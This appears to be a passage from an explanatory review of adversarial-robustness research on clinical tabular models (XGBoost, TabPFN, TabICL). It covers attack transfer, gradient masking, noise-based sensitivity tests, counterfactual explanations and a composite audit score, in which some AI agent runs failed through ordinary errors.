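*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no gradients, only the predicted class. It makes increasingly large changes to a record until the prediction flips, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last unsuccessful version and the first successful one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the prediction stays wrong. Its success rate was consistently above 90% across models, including tree ensembles. Because the attack searches outward until a prediction flips, the size of the final change is more informative than the success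 rate.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested trees on the WiDS intensive-care data, with the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as the earlier CAA experiments. CAA's gradient stage does not apply to trees, but its genetic search does. The researchers also tried records altered for one model on the others. The table gives the percentage of dying patients that each model flagged.

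| Model | Original | Direct CAA | Best transferred attack | Model used for the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 | TabICL |
| Random forest | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 | TabNet |
| TabPFN | 70.5 | 30.8 | 46.2 | TabICL |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 30.5 | 56.4 | TabTransformer |

XGBoost was therefore less robust than four of the five neural networks in the earlier CAA results, even though it has no gradient for an attack to use. Transfer varied widely between surrogates. Records made for TabNet did almost as much damage to the random forest as a direct attack, but the median surrogate only reduced XGBoost from 80% to 67%. An attacker who cannot test several surrogates on the target would not know which one to choose.

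### TabPFN and the missing gradient attack

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which developers train once on large numbers of synthetic tables. To predict a new patient's outcome, the model takes that patient's data and a context, which is data from a set of patients with known outcomes. It uses the context as examples and does not update its weights.

An attacker who knows which foundation model a hospital uses can build a surrogate by giving a copy of the model records from similar patients. Djilani and colleagues tried this with a tenth of the target's context. On the intensive-care data, the attack reduced the share of dying patients that TabPFN flagged from 70.5% to 36.9%, compared with 30.8% when the surrogate had the full context. For TabICL, the share fell to 50.4% with a tenth of the context and 30.5% with all of it. Keeping the context secret would therefore give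 TabPFN little protection if some of its records leaked. They also hardened the models by replacing context records with adversarial versions, which raised the share flagged under direct attack to 51.5% for TabPFN and 54.7% for TabICL.

A direct gradient attack can make TabPFN look safer than it is. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) compares TabPFN with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The test set had 142 patients, and projected gradient descent (PGD) took 20 steps from each of ten starting points. The last column gives the number of successful attacks on logistic regression multiplied by the share that also fooled TabPFN.

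| ε | PGD successes on logistic regression | Direct PGD successes on TabPFN | Logistic regression examples that fooled TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39 | 12 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 24 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 133 | 56 | 129 |

At ε = 0.5, attacking TabPFN through a simple linear surrogate produced almost four times as many adversarial examples as running PGD directly on TabPFN with full access to the model. This is a standard sign of gradient masking. A developer who ran only the direct attack would have concluded that TabPFN was much more robust than logistic regression.

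Scholten repeated the transfer test with FGSM on four more datasets. Between 96% and 100% of the linear models' adversarial examples fooled TabPFN on spam data, but as few as 31% did on radar data when the perturbation budget was small. The one medical dataset of the four, on survival after breast cancer surgery, had too few successful attacks on the linear models to be informative.

The intensive-care results are also mixed. After the gradient stage of CAA alone, TabPFN still flagged 49.2% of dying patients, slightly more than after the best transferred attack. For TabICL, the direct gradient attack was much stronger than any transferred attack. The lack of a useful gradient is therefore a poor defence, but no single substitute for the gradient works reliably on every model.

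### A sensitivity test with no attacker

Developers can also use adversarial examples to examine a model, even if no one has the motive or the access to hospital software to attack it. A gradient attack can show which patients are close to an alert threshold, which measurements influence the model most, and whether changing any of them moves the prediction in a medically implausible direction. *Toward an Understanding of Adversarial Examples in Clinical Trials*, by Papangelou, Sechidis and colleagues (2018), applies the idea of "adversarial patients" to models that estimate how trial participants would have fared under a different treatment.

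If a rise in creatinine within measurement error lowers the predicted risk of death, the developers have reason to investigate the model, even if no alert changes.

A flipped prediction is much weaker evidence of how often the model will fail in use. Finlayson and colleagues point out that adversarial noise has almost no chance of occurring by accident, so a model can be accurate and still be open to manipulation. If 20 measurements have independent errors, each equally likely to go in either direction, all 20 errors would go in the harmful direction in about one in a million records.

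Random errors also partly cancel, as in the 714-feature example. Suppose a model has 20 standardised measurements, each with a weight of +0.2 or −0.2. A sign step with ε = 0.1 shifts the logit by 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.40. If each measurement instead has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the resulting error in the logit has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09. The two perturbations have about the same Euclidean length.

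| | Sign step | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 0.05 above the alert threshold | Loses the alert | Loses it 29% of the time |
| Patient 0.30 above the threshold | Loses the alert | Loses it 0.04% of the time |
| 100 patients spread evenly from 0 to 0.40 above | All lose the alert | About 9 lose it |

Random error would also create about nine new alerts if patients were as common just below the threshold as just above it. Using the attack to estimate the effect of ordinary error would overstate that effect about elevenfold here.

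Developers can measure this for their own model with a matched random-noise test. They add random noise to the same features of the same patients as in the attack, with the same perturbation size and feasibility rules, and repeat this over many random draws. If the noise changes nearly as many alerts as the attack, the model has a problem with ordinary data quality. If the attack changes many alerts and the noise changes few, the weakness matters mainly where someone has a reason to exploit it. Detecting rare failures takes many draws, because zero failures in 1,000 independent trials is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

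Independent noise is only a starting point, because real errors often occur together. A badly calibrated analyser shifts the results of the same test for every patient, damaged blood cells falsely raise potassium readings, and a swapped sample replaces many results at once. A realistic evaluation would simulate such errors at the rates the hospital observes. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how often staff act on wrong predictions and what happens to those patients.

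### Counterfactual explanations

The purpose of a counterfactual explanation is to explain a decision or suggest how to change an outcome, for example by showing that a lower blood pressure would have taken a patient out of the high-risk group. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, point out that most methods for finding one solve the same kind of problem as an adversarial attack:

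minimise over x′:  loss(x′, desired prediction) + λ · distance(x, x′)

Here x′ is the changed record, and λ weights the size of the change, as in LowProFool. An attack aims to change the model's prediction without changing the patient's true risk, whereas useful advice has to change that risk.

Friedbaum and colleagues therefore restrict x′ to changes that are possible in practice and measure distance by the resources those changes require, such as money or staff time. They also set a target for the predicted probability instead of requiring the classification to change. Treatment that raises a cancer patient's chance of survival from 15% to 40% is valuable, but an ordinary counterfactual method would not count it as a counterfactual because death is still the more likely outcome.

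The model's output cannot prove that the true risk has changed. Friedbaum and colleagues therefore train a second model, the verifier, on pairs of real records to predict whether both have the same outcome. Suppose the original model gives a patient an 80% risk of death before a proposed change and 10% after it. If those risks were right, two such patients would have the same outcome with probability

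0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

If the verifier estimates 0.70 instead, the gap of 0.44 suggests the change has caused an error in the original model's prediction. The method rejects a change if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

Friedbaum and colleagues expect attacks on the original model not to work on the verifier, because it performs a different task. But the verifier learns from the same data and has nearly the same architecture, so the transfer results for tabular models are a reason to test that expectation. The verifier also learns associations, not causes. Doctors order lactate tests for patients who worry them, so patients without a lactate result may survive more often. Both models could therefore score skipping the test as an improvement, even though it would help no one. Friedbaum and colleagues rely on a list of permitted changes to rule out such suggestions, and someone with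 medical knowledge has to write it.

### An audit that reduces security to one score

Eniolade's July 2026 audit combines an FGSM test with three other measurements. For FGSM, the auditor trains a logistic regression surrogate on 30% of the training data, perturbs 100 test patients and subtracts the drop in AUROC from 1. The other components are:

- resistance to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data;
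- calibration, which scores zero once the average gap between predicted and observed risk reaches about 8 percentage points;
- boundary resistance, the average number of small steps towards a patient with the opposite outcome before the prediction changes.

The weighted sum runs from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more is rated "production", 65 to 80 is "conditional", and anything lower is "not recommended".

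| Model | FGSM (35%) | Membership (25%) | Calibration (20%) | Boundary (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.8 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.2 |
| Breast cancer, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.4 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.6 |
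| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.6 |
| Intensive care, XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.7 |

Eniolade trained the XGBoost models on FGSM examples and acknowledges two possible explanations for their perfect FGSM scores. The training may have worked, or the surrogate may have been so unlike XGBoost that its perturbations were effectively noise. Eniolade suggests reporting the surrogate's AUROC in future, but a surrogate can predict outcomes well and still disagree with the target model about individual patients. Comparing the two models' predictions would check their similarity more directly, and a search that needs no surrogate would be a stronger test.

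The breast cancer verdict depends on this uncertain result. XGBoost needs an FGSM score of at least 0.70 to reach 80 points. If XGBoost had the random forest's FGSM score of 0.521, its total would be 73.7 and its verdict would be "conditional".

Adding the components also hides trade-offs. On the intensive-care data, FGSM damaged the random forest far more than logistic regression, but the random forest still scored higher overall because it was better calibrated. A model that FGSM defeated completely could still score 65 and receive a "conditional" verdict if it scored perfectly on the other components.

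The total also does not measure whether the model is useful. A model that gave every patient the average risk would score close to 100, because its AUROC would be 0.5 before and after any attack, it would reveal nothing about individual training records, it would be well calibrated on average, and its prediction would never change.

Seven of the audit's 54 runs by AI agents failed, all with GPT-4o as the agent. It stopped without writing a result in five, submitted an empty file in one, and in the other calculated the components correctly but combined them into 34.8 instead of 56.8. A run earned full marks if its total was within 5 points of a reference answer and each component was within 0.10. The agents therefore showed that they could follow a written specification, but the audit did not test whether they could judge if the specified attack was strong enough. An agent that replaced the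 surrogate with a better attack and found XGBoost vulnerable would have lost marks.

A hospital could still use the score to compare successive versions of one model if the budget, feature scales and surrogate method stayed the same. It would need to report the four components and the ordinary AUROC alongside the total, and to use more than 100 patients. With 100 patients, a tenth of whom died, an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.09, which is large enough to hide a real change between versions.
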